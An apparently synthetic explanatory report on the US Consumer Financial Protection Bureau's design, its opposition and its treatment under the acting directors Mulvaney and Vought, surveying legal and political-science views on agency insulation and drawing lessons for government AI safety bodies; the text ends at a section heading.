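# The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau under hostile leadership, and what its history means for AI safety bodies

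## How the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was built and opposed

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is a US federal agency that regulates mortgages, credit cards, payday loans and other financial products sold to households. Congress created it in July 2010, after the 2008 financial crisis, and it took up most of its powers a year later. The law included several protections meant to keep the bureau's work from changing with each election. Two hostile heads have since tested those protections. Mick Mulvaney changed the bureau's course in 2017 and 2018, and Russell Vought tried to shut most of it down starting in February 2025. As of early December 2026, the bureau still exists under court orders, but it is much reduced.

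That record is useful to anyone designing an AI safety body, meaning a government institute or office that tests advanced AI systems for safety or oversees their developers. Such a body may also lose support for its mission when the government changes.

### From an essay to a statute

The idea for the bureau came from Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor at Harvard and later a Democratic senator. In her essay *Unsafe at Any Rate*, published in the summer of 2007, she wrote that nobody in America could buy a toaster with a one-in-five chance of burning the house down, but a family could refinance its home with a mortgage that had the same chance of putting it on the street. Warren attributed the difference to regulation. The Consumer Product Safety Commission oversaw safety standards that household goods had to meet before they were sold, and she proposed a Financial Product Safety Commission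 to do the same for loans.

Before the bureau existed, seven federal agencies shared responsibility for regulating consumer credit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)* (2014). Five of them supervised banks, thrifts and credit unions, and had to keep those firms solvent as well as make them treat customers lawfully. The Federal Trade Commission covered nonbank firms such as payday lenders and mortgage brokers, but it had no power to examine them routinely and could generally act only after a firm had broken the law. The Department of Housing and Urban Development also had some enforcement powers.

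Reformers had two complaints about this arrangement. The first was that a bank could switch regulators by changing its charter. The banking agencies drew much of their income from fees on the firms they supervised, so a strict agency risked losing both the firm and its fees. Many lenders had no federal supervision at all, and Warren reported that these companies had originated 52 percent of all subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) in 2005. The second complaint was that an agency whose main job is to keep banks solvent has little reason to object to a loan that hurts customers, since such a loan can be very profitable for the bank. Warren and a fellow law professor, Oren Bar-Gill, wrote that the banking regulators had "the authority but not the motivation", while the Federal Trade Commission had the motivation but too little authority.

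The proposal would probably not have become law without the crash of 2008, when losses on mortgages brought down some of the country's largest lenders and investment banks. The blog post *Financial Product Safety Commission notes and sources* (2009) recorded that by August 2009 both houses of Congress had bills to create Warren's commission, and the Obama administration had proposed its own Consumer Financial Protection Agency. The version that became law is Title X of the Dodd-Frank Act, the wider overhaul of financial regulation that President Obama signed on 21 July 2010.

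### What the bureau does

Title X moved most of the scattered consumer protection powers into the bureau. The bureau writes the detailed rules under older consumer laws, such as the Truth in Lending Act, which makes lenders disclose what a loan costs. It supervises firms by having examiners routinely inspect them for compliance, and it enforces the law by investigating firms and suing those that break it. It also takes complaints from the public about banks and lenders, and passes them to the company for an answer.

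Supervision is the least visible of these jobs and arguably the most important. Examiners can catch a bad practice before it does much damage, and they often settle the matter in private. Banks had long faced such examiners, but most non-bank lenders had never faced a federal one until Title X put them under the bureau's supervision. Among banks and credit unions, the bureau has primary enforcement authority over those with more than $10 billion in assets (Faegre Drinker, 2010). Smaller institutions stayed mainly with their old regulators, and Congress exempted some businesses, including car dealers.

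The bureau has won more than $21 billion in restitution for consumers, according to *Rise Economy v. Vought*, a case summary by the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal group that supports the bureau in court.

### Five protective features

Lawyers use the term "insulation" for the legal features that shield an agency's work from electoral change. The bureau had five such features that matter for its later history.

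The U.S. Code's *Establishment of the Bureau of Consumer Financial Protection* creates "an independent bureau" inside the Federal Reserve System, the US central bank, to deal only with consumer finance. Congress wanted to prevent bank regulators from again making consumer protection their lowest priority. Because the bureau was created by statute, a president cannot lawfully abolish it without an act of Congress.

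The bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, at the director's request. Most agencies are funded by appropriations, which is money that Congress grants by law, usually year by year. Congress made the exception so that a later Congress could not underfund the bureau through the annual budget. The Constitutional Accountability Center, which filed a brief for the law's two chief sponsors, Christopher Dodd and Barney Frank, adds that Congress had blamed the crisis partly on unsteady funding for financial regulators. The Center was advocating for its clients in a lawsuit, though Dodd and Frank were in a position to know.

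A single director runs the bureau for a five-year term, appointed by the president with the Senate's consent. The 2010 law let the president dismiss the director only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", a for-cause protection meant to prevent firings over policy. The Supreme Court struck down this protection in 2020, so presidents may now dismiss the director at will. The single-director structure came late. Warren had modeled her proposal on a commission, and the administration's 2009 plan had a board.

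The statute also gives the bureau mandatory duties, which it "shall" perform and which a court can order it to carry out. For example, it must collect and track complaints and report regularly to Congress. It must have certain named offices, including ones for fair lending, financial education, military families and older Americans. Congress also ordered particular regulations, which *The Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act* (Copeland, 2010) set out for members five weeks after the signing. These duties exist to prevent a director from quietly dropping work he or she dislikes.

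Most of the bureau's staff are career civil servants, so under general federal employment law they keep their jobs when administrations change and can contest a dismissal. Those rights are meant to prevent a new head from replacing experts with loyalists. They do less to protect the size of the workforce, because the statute lets the director "fix the number" of employees. The bureau's deputy director relied on those words when he proposed a restructuring in March 2026 (Gradler, 2026, *CFPB Workforce Restructuring Plan*).

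### A mission without settled support

Opponents saw most of this insulation as the bureau's chief defect. Within weeks of the signing, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine described the bureau's powers as "broad and largely unchecked" in *Congress Creates Bureau of Consumer Financial Protection* (2010). Congress had approved the final text of Dodd-Frank largely along party lines, by 237 to 192 in the House and 60 to 39 in the Senate, with three Republicans in favour in each chamber.

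After losing the vote on the law, Republicans tried to block the appointment of a director. In May 2011, two months before the bureau was due to open, 44 Republican senators told Obama in a letter that they would support no nominee, "regardless of party affiliation", until Congress changed the bureau's structure. HousingWire's *GOP senators stifle CFPB director nomination process* quoted the letter, and Roll Call's *Senate GOP Pledges to Block Nominee Without Changes to Consumer Agency* (2011) named the only two Republicans who had not signed, Scott Brown and Lisa Murkowski. The signatories had enough votes to block any nominee, because 41 senators can sustain a filibuster.

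Without a director, the bureau could use the powers it had inherited from older regulators, but not its new powers over non-bank lenders. A minority of the Senate could therefore block a director's confirmation and keep part of the law from taking effect without repealing it.

The senators demanded a bipartisan board in place of the single director, annual appropriations in place of Federal Reserve money, and a check on the bureau's rules to protect banks' safety and soundness. They repeated these demands in a second letter in February 2013, which the Office of Mitch McConnell published as *McConnell, 42 Senators Demand Accountability and Transparency* (2013). The first two demands would have removed features that protected the bureau. The third would have restored some influence to the banking regulators, whose priorities had been the reason for creating a separate agency. Dodd-Frank already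 let a council of financial regulators overturn a bureau rule, but only by a supermajority. In *Statement of Travis Plunkett Regarding Announcement by 44 Senators*, Plunkett (2011) replied for the Consumer Federation of America that Congress had considered and rejected all three demands in 2010. American Banker's *Senate GOP Vows Not to Confirm Any CFPB Nominee Without Agency Changes* also described Republicans as refighting a battle they had lost.

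Some opponents wanted a more constrained agency, and others wanted none. The senators called themselves "supporters of strong and effective consumer protections", and their request for a board was hardly extreme, since Warren and Obama had both started with something similar. But by January 2014, the Congressional Research Service noted, members of Congress had also introduced bills to abolish the bureau. While the bureau had no director, both groups could vote the same way.

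Obama nominated Richard Cordray, a former attorney general of Ohio, to lead the bureau in July 2011. Republicans blocked a vote that December. On 4 January 2012 Obama installed him anyway by recess appointment, which the Constitution allows while the Senate is away. It was doubtful whether the Senate really was away, because it had been holding very brief sessions every few days. In January 2013 a federal appeals court ruled against recess appointments that Obama had made to the National Labor Relations Board on the same day. McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, argued that the ruling applied equally to Cordray.

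The Senate confirmed Cordray by 66 votes to 34 on 16 July 2013, when the bureau was almost two years old. He was its first director whose authority nobody could seriously question. Democrats had threatened to change the filibuster rules, and enough Republicans gave way to avoid that. Republicans got none of the three structural changes they had wanted.

### Redirection, dismantling and the bureau's heads

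In this report, a political principal is an elected or appointed official with authority over an agency, such as a president, a minister or the agency's own politically appointed head. Redirection means changing what an agency does while it keeps operating under the same law. Dismantling means removing an agency's staff, money or functions so that it can no longer do its work, whether or not its law is repealed.

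An agency head who stops bringing lawsuits redirects the agency, and a successor can resume them within weeks. Dismissing the lawyers begins to dismantle it, because a successor must first recruit and train new ones. Mulvaney mostly redirected the bureau. Gupta, Friedman and colleagues' *En Banc Brief of Plaintiffs-Appellees* (2026), filed for the staff union and its allies, describes an attempt to dismantle it in February 2025. Within days of taking over, Vought had ordered all staff to stop work, and the bureau was cancelling contracts, closing offices and preparing to eliminate more than a thousand posts. The government denied in court that it was closing the agency, but the trial judge did not believe the denial after hearing two days of evidence.

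The bureau has had only three Senate-confirmed directors, and none since President Trump dismissed Rohit Chopra in February 2025. The administration has since named three candidates. It moved the first, Jonathan McKernan, to a Treasury post, and the Senate never acted on the second, Stuart Levenbach, whose nomination prolonged Vought's time as acting director, according to National Mortgage News' *Trump picks Brian Johnson, former CFPB No. 2, to lead bureau*. Trump nominated the third, Brian Johnson, on 10 June 2026. The Senate Banking Committee approved him 13 to 11 along party lines on 17 September, according to Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026). The full Senate had still not voted in early December, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged senators to confirm him swiftly in *Support for the Nomination of Brian Johnson to be the Director*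 (2026). The Chamber praised the bureau's "critical mission" and called for "foundational structural reform", much as the Republican senators had in 2013.

In the list of heads below, the bureau's age is counted from 21 July 2011, when it took over its powers from the older regulators.

| Head | Took charge | Position | Age of the bureau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Warren | September 2010 | Treasury adviser setting up the bureau | Not yet open |
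| Raj Date | August 2011 | Treasury adviser; no director in post | Under 1 month |
| Richard Cordray | 4 January 2012 | Director by recess appointment; confirmed 16 July 2013 | 5 months (almost 2 years at confirmation) |
| Mick Mulvaney | November 2017 | Acting director | 6 years 4 months |
| Kathleen Kraninger | December 2018 | Confirmed director | 7 years 4 months |
| Dave Uejio | January 2021 | Acting director | 9 years 6 months |
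| Rohit Chopra | October 2021 | Confirmed director | 10 years 2 months |
| Scott Bessent | Early February 2025 | Acting director, for five days | 13 years 6 months |
| Russell Vought | 7 February 2025 | Acting director | 13 years 6 months |
| Mark Paoletta | 1 August 2026 | Acting director, still in post in early December 2026 | 15 years |

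## Four views of what the bureau's history shows

Close observers of the bureau agree on most of the events but disagree about the lesson. One group thinks elected officials finally brought the agency under control. A second credits the 2010 law with saving the bureau from two hostile heads, while a third complains that the law saved little more than the bureau's legal existence. A fourth thinks the legal details mattered less than who was organised to defend the agency.

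### Redirection as democratic control

Defenders of Mulvaney and Vought point out that a regulator makes political choices. The bureau's director decides which firms to sue, which rules to write and how broadly to interpret a phrase like "unfair, deceptive, or abusive". Each choice harms somebody, often a borrower who can no longer get a loan. In a democracy, they argue, the person who makes such choices should answer to someone voters can remove.

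Mulvaney set out this view in an email to the bureau's staff in January 2018, two months after he took over. According to the National Law Review's summary, he quoted his predecessor, Richard Cordray, as saying that the bureau "absolutely" pushed the envelope, and wrote that this philosophy frightened him a little. The bureau would enforce the law Congress had passed, "but we go no further". It would sue over measurable harm that consumers could not have avoided, and would stop "regulation by enforcement", which meant announcing a new reading of the law by suing a firm that had no warning of it. Mulvaney wanted the bureau to work for lenders as well as borrowers, and to change its priorities. He pointed out that a third of complaints concerned debt collection, while relatively few concerned payday loans or prepaid cards, on which the bureau had just finished writing rules.

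In April, Mulvaney told a House committee in *Written Testimony of Mick Mulvaney, Acting Director, Bureau of Consumer Financial Protection* that many members disliked what he was doing, just as many had disliked what Cordray did. He called this shared frustration a "warning sign" and predicted that the cycle would "repeat ad infinitum" until Congress made the bureau accountable. This is a better argument than his remark to a bank association that month that "elections do have consequences", because it applies whoever runs the bureau. Democrats now had as little power over Mulvaney as Republicans had had over Cordray.

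Mulvaney asked Congress for four changes to the law:

- Congress would fund the bureau through appropriations.
- Major rules would need Congress's approval before they took effect. Congress could already cancel a rule by passing a resolution, as it had just done with the bureau's rule on arbitration agreements. Under Mulvaney's proposal a rule would fail unless Congress acted.
- The director would answer to the president, who could dismiss him or her "without cause", as JD Supra explained the request.
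- The bureau would get an independent inspector general of its own.

According to McIntyre's *CFPB Chief Urges Changes to CFPB Structure*, Mulvaney called the bureau "far too powerful" in his covering message and said its design favoured "administrative absolutism". His requests for congressional appropriations and approval of rules would strengthen Congress, while letting the president dismiss the director at will would strengthen the president. The difference matters when a president dislikes a law that Congress has left in force. Mulvaney also noted that no other official had approved his recommendations to end the bureau's independence, because Dodd-Frank has the director send Congress independent recommendations.

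Judge Brett Kavanaugh made the same argument on constitutional grounds. In *PHH v. CFPB*, a mortgage lender that the bureau had penalised challenged the director's for-cause protection. The full federal appeals court in Washington upheld the protection in January 2018, and Kavanaugh dissented. He accepted that Congress had long created independent agencies, but pointed out that several members had almost always run them. He argued that members of a commission can debate one another and warn the public in a dissent, while a lone director faces no such internal check. He thought the five-year term made this worse, because a new president might have to keep a predecessor's director for most of a four-year term. Kavanaugh would have struck down the for-cause protection and left the rest of the bureau in place. The Supreme Court, which he had joined by then, reached that result in 2020.

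The dissent draws on an older argument that if no elected official can direct a regulator, voters cannot punish anyone for what the regulator does. The Supreme Court raised this concern in *Free Enterprise Fund*, a 2010 case about a board that oversees auditors. The board's members were protected from removal, and the president could act against them only through other officials who were also protected. The article *Congressional Control of Agency Expertise* quotes the Court's objection that "the diffusion of power carries with it a diffusion of accountability".

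Vought (2026), in *Testimony of the Honorable Russell T. Vought*, made the harshest version of the case to the Senate Banking Committee on 16 July 2026. He called the agency he had inherited "weaponized" and "out-of-control", and cited an estimate by the president's Council of Economic Advisers that the bureau had cost consumers between $237 billion and $369 billion since 2011. He welcomed White House review of the bureau's draft rules, and read *Slaughter*, a recent Supreme Court decision about the president's power over the Federal Trade Commission, as confirming that no "independent agencies" exist. Responding to criticism for dropping lawsuits, he said the cancelled cases rested on "novel legal theories" and that the bureau now looked for identifiable victims, Banking Dive reported.

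This position's strength is that broad statutes leave gaps that somebody has to fill, and an elected president has a better claim to fill them than a director whom the previous president chose. A consumer advocate who objected to Mulvaney's priorities could hardly say that the law required Cordray's.

The argument is harder to extend to dismantling, because staffing an agency to carry out its legal duties is not one of those gaps. Vought seems to have seen this difficulty. He told senators that he had tried to "downscale this agency to the maximum extent possible" and that the bureau should not exist in its current form, but insisted that he had run it in accordance with its legal purpose. A week later, Brian Johnson, the nominee for director, was more cautious and promised to "faithfully execute the law as written" (Johnson, 2026, *Testimony of Brian Johnson*).

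Supporters of this view also want insulation when they like the bureau's policy. French Hill, the Republican who chairs the House committee, praised the bureau's new discipline at a hearing on 15 July 2026. According to Orrick's *CFPB acting director defends downsizing, calls for structural reform* (2026), he then warned that a future director could reverse it "with the stroke of a pen". His committee had just published a draft bill that, according to the Consumer Bankers Association's *Now is the Time for Congress to Reboot the CFPB*, would revise the bureau's funding and governance and increase congressional oversight.

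### Design that holds a mission in place

A few months after Dodd-Frank passed, the law professor Rachel Barkow wrote in *Insulating Agencies* (2010) that "one person's political pressure is another person's democratic accountability." She conceded that insulating an agency makes it somewhat less accountable, but thought this was justified where pressure comes almost entirely from one side, as it does in consumer protection.

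Her argument starts from capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. A lender has good reason to follow every draft rule and pay lawyers to fight it, while a borrower with a few hundred dollars at stake does not. Regulated firms also donate to political campaigns, so the legislators who oversee an agency hear from them often. Officials may hope to work for these firms, which also hold much of the information the agency needs. On this account, an agency that follows political pressure will tend to regulate too little even without corruption, and more "accountability" can give the best-organised party more influence.

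Lawyers had usually defined an independent agency by three features: the president could dismiss its heads only for cause, several members ran it, and it did not have to send its rules to the White House for review. Barkow showed that these features could achieve little by themselves. Her main example was the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which Warren had taken as her model. Its commissioners had for-cause protection and seven-year terms, but in its first five years it issued only one safety standard, for swimming pool slides. Between 1975 and 1990 its budget fell by 60 percent after inflation, and its staff by 41 percent.

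The commission's procedures made things worse. Congress had told it to invite outsiders to draft its standards and expected consumer groups to take part, but only manufacturers could afford to. Another provision made the commission consult a manufacturer before releasing information that identified the company. This made it harder to use publicity, one of the few weapons a small agency has.

Barkow therefore looked for features that would offset industry's advantages, and called them "equalizing factors". She named five:

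- a source of money that neither the president nor Congress controls year by year;
- rules on whom a president may appoint and where officials may work afterwards;
- protection from vetoes by other federal agencies;
- a role for the states, especially power for their attorneys general to enforce the same law;
- political tools, such as a research staff, the freedom to publish, and allies in elected office.

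State attorneys general matter most for an agency under hostile leadership. Most are elected, and they come from both parties. When a president loses interest in enforcement, some will usually have reason to step in, as they did during the deregulation of the 1980s. State enforcement helps only when an agency does too little, which is the danger Barkow had in mind.

The bureau had several of these features from the start: funding from the Federal Reserve, a research function, a public complaint system, and a provision letting state attorneys general bring claims under Dodd-Frank. It lacked a board, which Barkow thought would be harder to capture. But she did not expect too much of boards. Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush needed about twenty months on average to gain a majority for their party on the commissions they inherited, and the commissions then went along with them, so a board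 delays a hostile president by a year or two. Barkow also warned against judging any feature alone, because powerful interests look for the weakest point in a structure.

Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown University, answered the accountability objection more directly. In *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau: An Introduction* (2013) and in testimony to Congress, he argued that the bureau already faced more checks than other bank regulators did. Congress had capped its funding and required its director to testify twice a year. The bureau had to consult small businesses before proposing some of its rules, a council of other regulators could veto them, and courts could review its actions. The Federal Reserve and the main bank supervisors also raised their own money, yet few senators called them unaccountable. Levitin thought the bureau's critics objected largely to its mission,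 even when they criticized its structure.

Consumer groups said much the same about Mulvaney's requests. Americans for Financial Reform, a coalition that had campaigned for the bureau, predicted that funding the bureau through appropriations would force it to "plead for money with strings attached" from legislators who took donations from the industry. Gilbert, replying for the advocacy group Public Citizen in *Mulvaney's Proposals Are a Knife in the Heart of the CFPB* (2018), said the episode showed the danger of putting someone who disagrees with an agency's mission in charge of it. The design argument has a gap here, since Dodd-Frank did nothing to stop a president from choosing such a person.

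In her opening remarks at Johnson's hearing on 23 July 2026, Warren said that Vought had spent eighteen months trying to kill the agency (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Delivers Remarks At Hearing Of Trump CFPB Nominee Brian Johnson*, 2026). "He failed," she said, but he had "done plenty of damage", which she put at more than $26 billion in costs to families. Her claim that the bureau survived supports its design, but the losses she described raise the question of how much a design is worth if it allows damage on that scale.

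Barkow's theory was designed for industries that slowly gain influence over an agency through lobbying and jobs, and for presidents who favour those industries. She did not consider at length an agency head who would cancel the agency's own contracts and try to dismiss most of its workforce. In his reply, *Agency Hygiene* (2010), the law professor Nicholas Bagley pointed out a related gap, which is that good design does not settle what to do once an agency has been captured. He wrote that politicians need good information and political will to respond, and that Congress might take a very long time to enact structural reform.

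### Legal existence without capacity

A third group of scholars focuses mainly on capacity. A law can require that an agency exist, have a director and pursue certain goals, but it is much harder to write one that keeps skilled people in their jobs and lets them work.

In *Structural Deregulation* (2021), law professors Jody Freeman and Sharon Jacobs distinguish between repealing an agency's rules, which they call "substantive" deregulation, and undermining its ability to act, which they call "structural" deregulation. To repeal a rule, the agency usually has to publish its reasons and invite comments. Opponents can sue, and a later administration can put the rule back. Structural deregulation targets the staff, leadership, money, expertise and reputation on which all the agency's work depends.

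The methods Freeman and Jacobs call "death by a thousand cuts" look like ordinary management. A president leaves senior posts empty or fills them with temporary heads, so nobody has the standing to defend the agency or plan beyond a few months. Managers can stop consulting the experts, move money and staff away from work they dislike, or occupy the remaining employees with pointless tasks. Officials may also disparage their own agency in public, which makes it harder to recruit and gives firms less reason to take it seriously. Each of these acts has an innocent explanation, and the harm shows only when they add up.

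Freeman and Jacobs found that the law offers the least help where the damage is greatest. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, exempts matters of "agency management or personnel" from its rulemaking requirements. Courts generally hold that the act does not cover the president. Congress has passed laws to protect the civil service, limit temporary appointments and stop presidents from withholding money, but Freeman and Jacobs argue that presidents can work around all of them. They trace these methods back to Richard Nixon, who refused to spend money Congress had granted, and Ronald Reagan, whose administration deliberately left agencies short of staff. They expect that a president of either party could use them.

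David Noll, another law professor, defined the same conduct by its purpose. *Administrative Sabotage* (Noll 2022) applied that term to an agency that deliberately seeks to "kill or nullify" a program Congress has told it to run. An agency kills a program by stripping it of legal force, for example by persuading a court to strike down the statute, and nullifies it by leaving the law in place without practical effect. Noll used tax audits to distinguish sabotage from neglect. A tax agency that refuses to carry out ten thousand audits ordered by Congress is slacking, but if it also fires everyone who knows how to do an audit, it has committed sabotage, because the next head cannot simply restart the work.

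Noll opened his article by accusing Mulvaney of trying to cripple the bureau by requesting no money for it, delaying its rules and backing a lawsuit against its structure. That is a stronger charge than saying he redirected the bureau, and it depends on what he intended.

Noll sorted the methods of sabotage by their target. "Systemic" sabotage weakens an agency as a whole. A president can appoint a head who opposes the agency's mission, leave the post empty, or dismiss officials who resist. The administration can also underfund the agency, reorganise its offices, or impose "metarules", Noll's term for rules about how the agency must make rules. "Programmatic" sabotage targets a single program. An agency can rewrite the program's regulations, excuse firms from its requirements, stop enforcing it, or cut off the contractors and grant recipients who carry it out. Noll's list also includes public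 disinformation and "friendly litigation", in which the government sides with the people suing to overturn its own program.

He said these methods appeal to presidents because repeal is hard. A bill to abolish a program must pass both houses of Congress and usually survive a filibuster. It also alerts the people who would lose from it, as Republicans found when they failed to repeal President Obama's health insurance law in 2017. A president who quietly damages a program through administrative action can get some of the same results with less opposition.

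Noll thought courts would seldom stop officials from carrying out a law in bad faith. The Constitution requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed", but he found no case in which a federal court had held that a president or agency broke that duty by acting in bad faith. Judges dislike probing officials' motives, and government lawyers can nearly always supply a respectable reason for a reorganisation. In 2019 the Supreme Court did reject the Commerce Department's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census as contrived, but Noll expected later officials to respond by preparing better explanations.

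Courts are more willing to act, however, when a statute imposes a specific duty that leaves an official no discretion, though even then they may hesitate. In 1974 a federal appeals court agreed with the National Treasury Employees Union that Nixon had unlawfully withheld a pay raise from federal workers. Out of respect for his office, the court declared what the law required but did not order him to pay. The same union represents the bureau's staff in the current litigation, and the bureau's statute imposes many specific duties of this kind.

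Noll also gave the fullest answer to the claim that elections justify this conduct. He pointed out that practically the same people elect the president and Congress as a whole, and that a statute has survived many more chances for opponents to object. He cited an estimate that a candidate can win the presidency with the support of as little as 25 percent of the national electorate. Scholars who favour strong presidential control, such as Elena Kagan before she joined the Supreme Court, wanted it so that the government would carry out its laws coherently, and did not defend a power to stop carrying them out. Noll conceded that laws lag behind public opinion, but said the Constitution allows that lag in return for stability.

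He conceded that a president who had undermined the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 would have been right to do so, even though it would have been sabotage, so the objection is not absolute. An opponent who sincerely believes that the bureau has cost consumers hundreds of billions of dollars might claim the same excuse, though the comparison with slavery is not close.

An investigator looking for sabotage in Noll's sense has to establish what officials intended, while one looking for structural deregulation can mostly rely on counting staff, examinations and lawsuits and estimating how long it would take to restore them. The two articles also differ on remedies. Freeman and Jacobs think only pushback from Congress can stop a determined president. Noll puts more hope in how Congress writes statutes. He would restrict who may lead an agency, delegate less discretion and divide the work among several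 bodies, so that no single official can stop all of it. His approach is close to Barkow's, except that hers was designed to protect agencies from industry and his is designed to protect them from the government.

### Organised support decides

The last view is that legal design is more a result of politics than a defence against it. Terry Moe, a political scientist at Stanford University, set out the theory in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989). One of his cases was the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which Barkow later studied too.

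Moe argued that nobody with power over an agency's design has effectiveness as their main goal. Opponents who lose the vote on whether to create the agency still have a say when Congress designs it. They ask for extra reviews, divided authority and tight budgets, which make the agency slow and easy to attack. Its supporters know they will lose office some day, so they try to protect it from their successors by writing detailed instructions into the law and limiting political control. Those restrictions also make the agency clumsy. The finished structure is a compromise shaped partly by people who want the agency to fail.

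The product safety commission is a good example of this. Barkow, drawing partly on Moe, writes that Nixon wanted to put the new regulator inside an existing department. Consumer groups did not trust him and won an independent commission, but the same law set budget ceilings and limits on publicity that later held the commission back and made its independence much less useful.

The bureau's design shows the same signs of bargaining. Banks wanted an existing regulator to handle consumer protection, and their opposition helped push the Obama administration to give up a freestanding agency. Car dealers won their exemption, and other regulators won their veto. Moe's theory does not predict everything, however. Giving up a freestanding agency was a concession to opponents, but it placed the bureau inside the Federal Reserve, whose funding is one of the bureau's strongest protections.

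Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard University, followed the fight over financial reform as it happened. In *Institutional Strangulation* (2010) he described it as a contest between a large, mostly unorganised public and a small, wealthy and well-organised minority. The Constitution gives such a minority several places to block a bill, and Carpenter found other obstacles that it does not mention. Committees delayed, existing regulators defended their territory and reputations, and finance professionals were slow to take outsiders seriously. He also thought the sex of some leading reformers counted against them. His account suggests that passing the law did not change the balance of power much, because the groups that had nearly blocked the bureau still had the same money and the same reasons to oppose it.

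In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Eric Patashnik compared what happened to laws that served the general public at the expense of narrow interests after Congress enacted them. The tax reform of 1986 closed many loopholes, but Congress opened new ones over the following years. Airline deregulation survived because new carriers entered the industry and old ones reorganised or failed, so that soon hardly anyone had an interest in restoring the old system. The trading scheme for sulphur dioxide pollution lasted partly because power companies came to own permits that repeal would have made worthless. Patashnik concluded that a reform is safe when it breaks up the coalition against it, or when people and firms make investments that depend on it.

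By that standard, a consumer regulator starts at a disadvantage. Its benefits reach millions of people in small amounts, often as fees they were never charged, and few of them know they have anything to defend. National Mortgage Professional's *Vought To Face Congress Over CFPB Overhaul, Enforcement Pullback* (2026) mentions a poll that suggested broad support for the bureau across party lines. Moe and Patashnik would not find that very reassuring, because people who tell a pollster they approve of an agency may never write to a senator about it, let alone pay for a lawsuit. The support that counts comes from a smaller number of people and groups who will act, such as a staff union, state officials, consumer groups with lawyers, or firms that have built their business around the rules.

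The main weakness of this view is that it can explain almost any outcome after the fact. Whether an agency survives or fails, the result can be put down to the strength of its supporters. To be useful, the theory has to identify those supporters beforehand and show what they did. It also has to separate their influence from that of the law, because organised groups often work through legal rights. A union, for example, can sue to save an agency only if some statute gives it a claim.

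### Where the views part on the facts

Much of the disagreement between Mulvaney and his critics is about values, which the bureau's history cannot settle. Someone who thinks a president should control every regulator will not change their mind because an independent one performed well. But each view also includes claims about cause and effect, and the bureau's fifteen years provide some evidence on those.

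The views differ most clearly on leadership rules. Kavanaugh and Barkow both assumed that for-cause protection and fixed terms limit a president's control over an agency, which Kavanaugh feared and Barkow wanted. If they were right, the bureau's course should have depended heavily on whether a president could dismiss the director and name a temporary replacement, whereas if Moe was right, a determined president would have gained control regardless.

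The two sides also agreed that the source of the bureau's funding matters, which is why Mulvaney wanted Congress to control it through appropriations and consumer groups resisted. Funding from the Federal Reserve makes it harder for a hostile Congress to cut off the bureau's money, but it may not help when a director declines to request that money. Freeman and Jacobs would look first at the director's refusal, since their theory concerns attacks from inside an agency.

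The second and third views disagree most about mandatory duties. If judges relied on the word "shall" to keep people and offices in place, careful drafting protected some capacity and Noll was too pessimistic about the courts. But the law preserved little more than the bureau's outward form if the bureau met its duties with a handful of employees and a website.

The effect of outside supporters is harder to isolate. Doing so means establishing whether they changed an outcome that the statute alone would not have changed, and whether they organised before the attack or in response to it. Metzger (2011), in *Designing Agency Independence*, recognised early that Dodd-Frank offered an unusual chance to test theories of agency design against practice.

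Even firm answers about the bureau might not apply to AI safety bodies. The bureau had a detailed statute, had carried out thousands of routine examinations and had a record of returning money to identifiable people. A body that tests AI models may have been set up by a minister's decision, with few legal duties for a court to enforce and no refunds to point to. It may depend on a few specialists whom AI companies would gladly hire. On the third view, these differences make such a body more fragile than the bureau, while on the fourth, its fragility would depend on whether anyone outside government had come to rely on its work.

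## Do rules on who may lead an agency protect its mission?

When Donald Trump became president in January 2017, he could remove the bureau's director, Richard Cordray, only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Cordray's five-year term ran until July 2018. Several Republicans in Congress urged Trump to accuse Cordray of one of these faults and fire him. Trump never did, and Cordray stayed for ten months, long enough to finish two major rules. The protection worked until Cordray chose to leave, eight months before his term ended. Soon afterwards he entered the race for governor of Ohio.

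### Two acting directors

On Friday 24 November 2017, Cordray promoted his chief of staff, Leandra English, to deputy director and then resigned, telling the staff that she would be acting director. That evening the White House announced that Mick Mulvaney, who ran the president's budget office, would have the job. English sued on Sunday night. On Monday both sent emails to the staff as acting director, and Mulvaney told employees to disregard instructions from English.

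Each had a statute to rely on. Under Dodd-Frank, the director appoints a deputy, who "shall" serve as acting director "in the absence or unavailability of the Director". The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 (the Vacancies Act) covers most senior posts in the government and applies when a Senate-confirmed official "dies, resigns, or is otherwise unable to perform" the job. The official's first assistant takes over by default, but the president may instead choose a senior employee of the agency or someone the Senate has confirmed to a different post. Mulvaney was in the last group.

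English argued that a director who has resigned is plainly unavailable, and that "shall" left the president no choice. She added that Dodd-Frank was the later and more specific law. An earlier House version of the bill had applied the Vacancies Act to the post, but Congress replaced that language with the clause about the deputy. She also argued from the law's purpose, since Congress had called the bureau independent and the head of the White House budget office works directly for the president.

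The government's lawyers conceded that a resignation made the director "unavailable". They argued that the clause only named a default successor, as the Vacancies Act does for other agencies, and that the president could still pick someone else. The Vacancies Act is normally the only way to fill a post temporarily, except where another statute names a successor. English read the exception to mean that only the other statute then applies. The government read it to mean that the president may use either law, as a federal appeals court in California had in 2016. Dodd-Frank also applies general federal laws about officers to the bureau unless a statute expressly provides otherwise, and Congress had not expressly excluded the Vacancies Act.

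Judge Timothy Kelly refused English a temporary order on 28 November and a preliminary injunction on 10 January 2018. He thought she would probably lose, because the two laws could operate side by side. An appeals court heard the case in April, but English resigned in July and dropped it, so no higher court chose between the two readings. English probably understood better what Congress wanted, though the government's reading of the text was safer. Congress could have settled the matter in her favour by adding a short phrase excluding the Vacancies Act.

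A court victory might not have kept English in charge for long, because Trump could have nominated a director at once and Republicans held the Senate. Appointing Mulvaney spared Trump the wait for a confirmed director, which lasted until December 2018, when the Senate approved Kathleen Kraninger by 50 votes to 49. Before any judge ruled, the bureau's general counsel had told staff to treat Mulvaney as acting director, and English held the title of deputy for seven months without running the bureau.

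### Seila Law and the director's job protection

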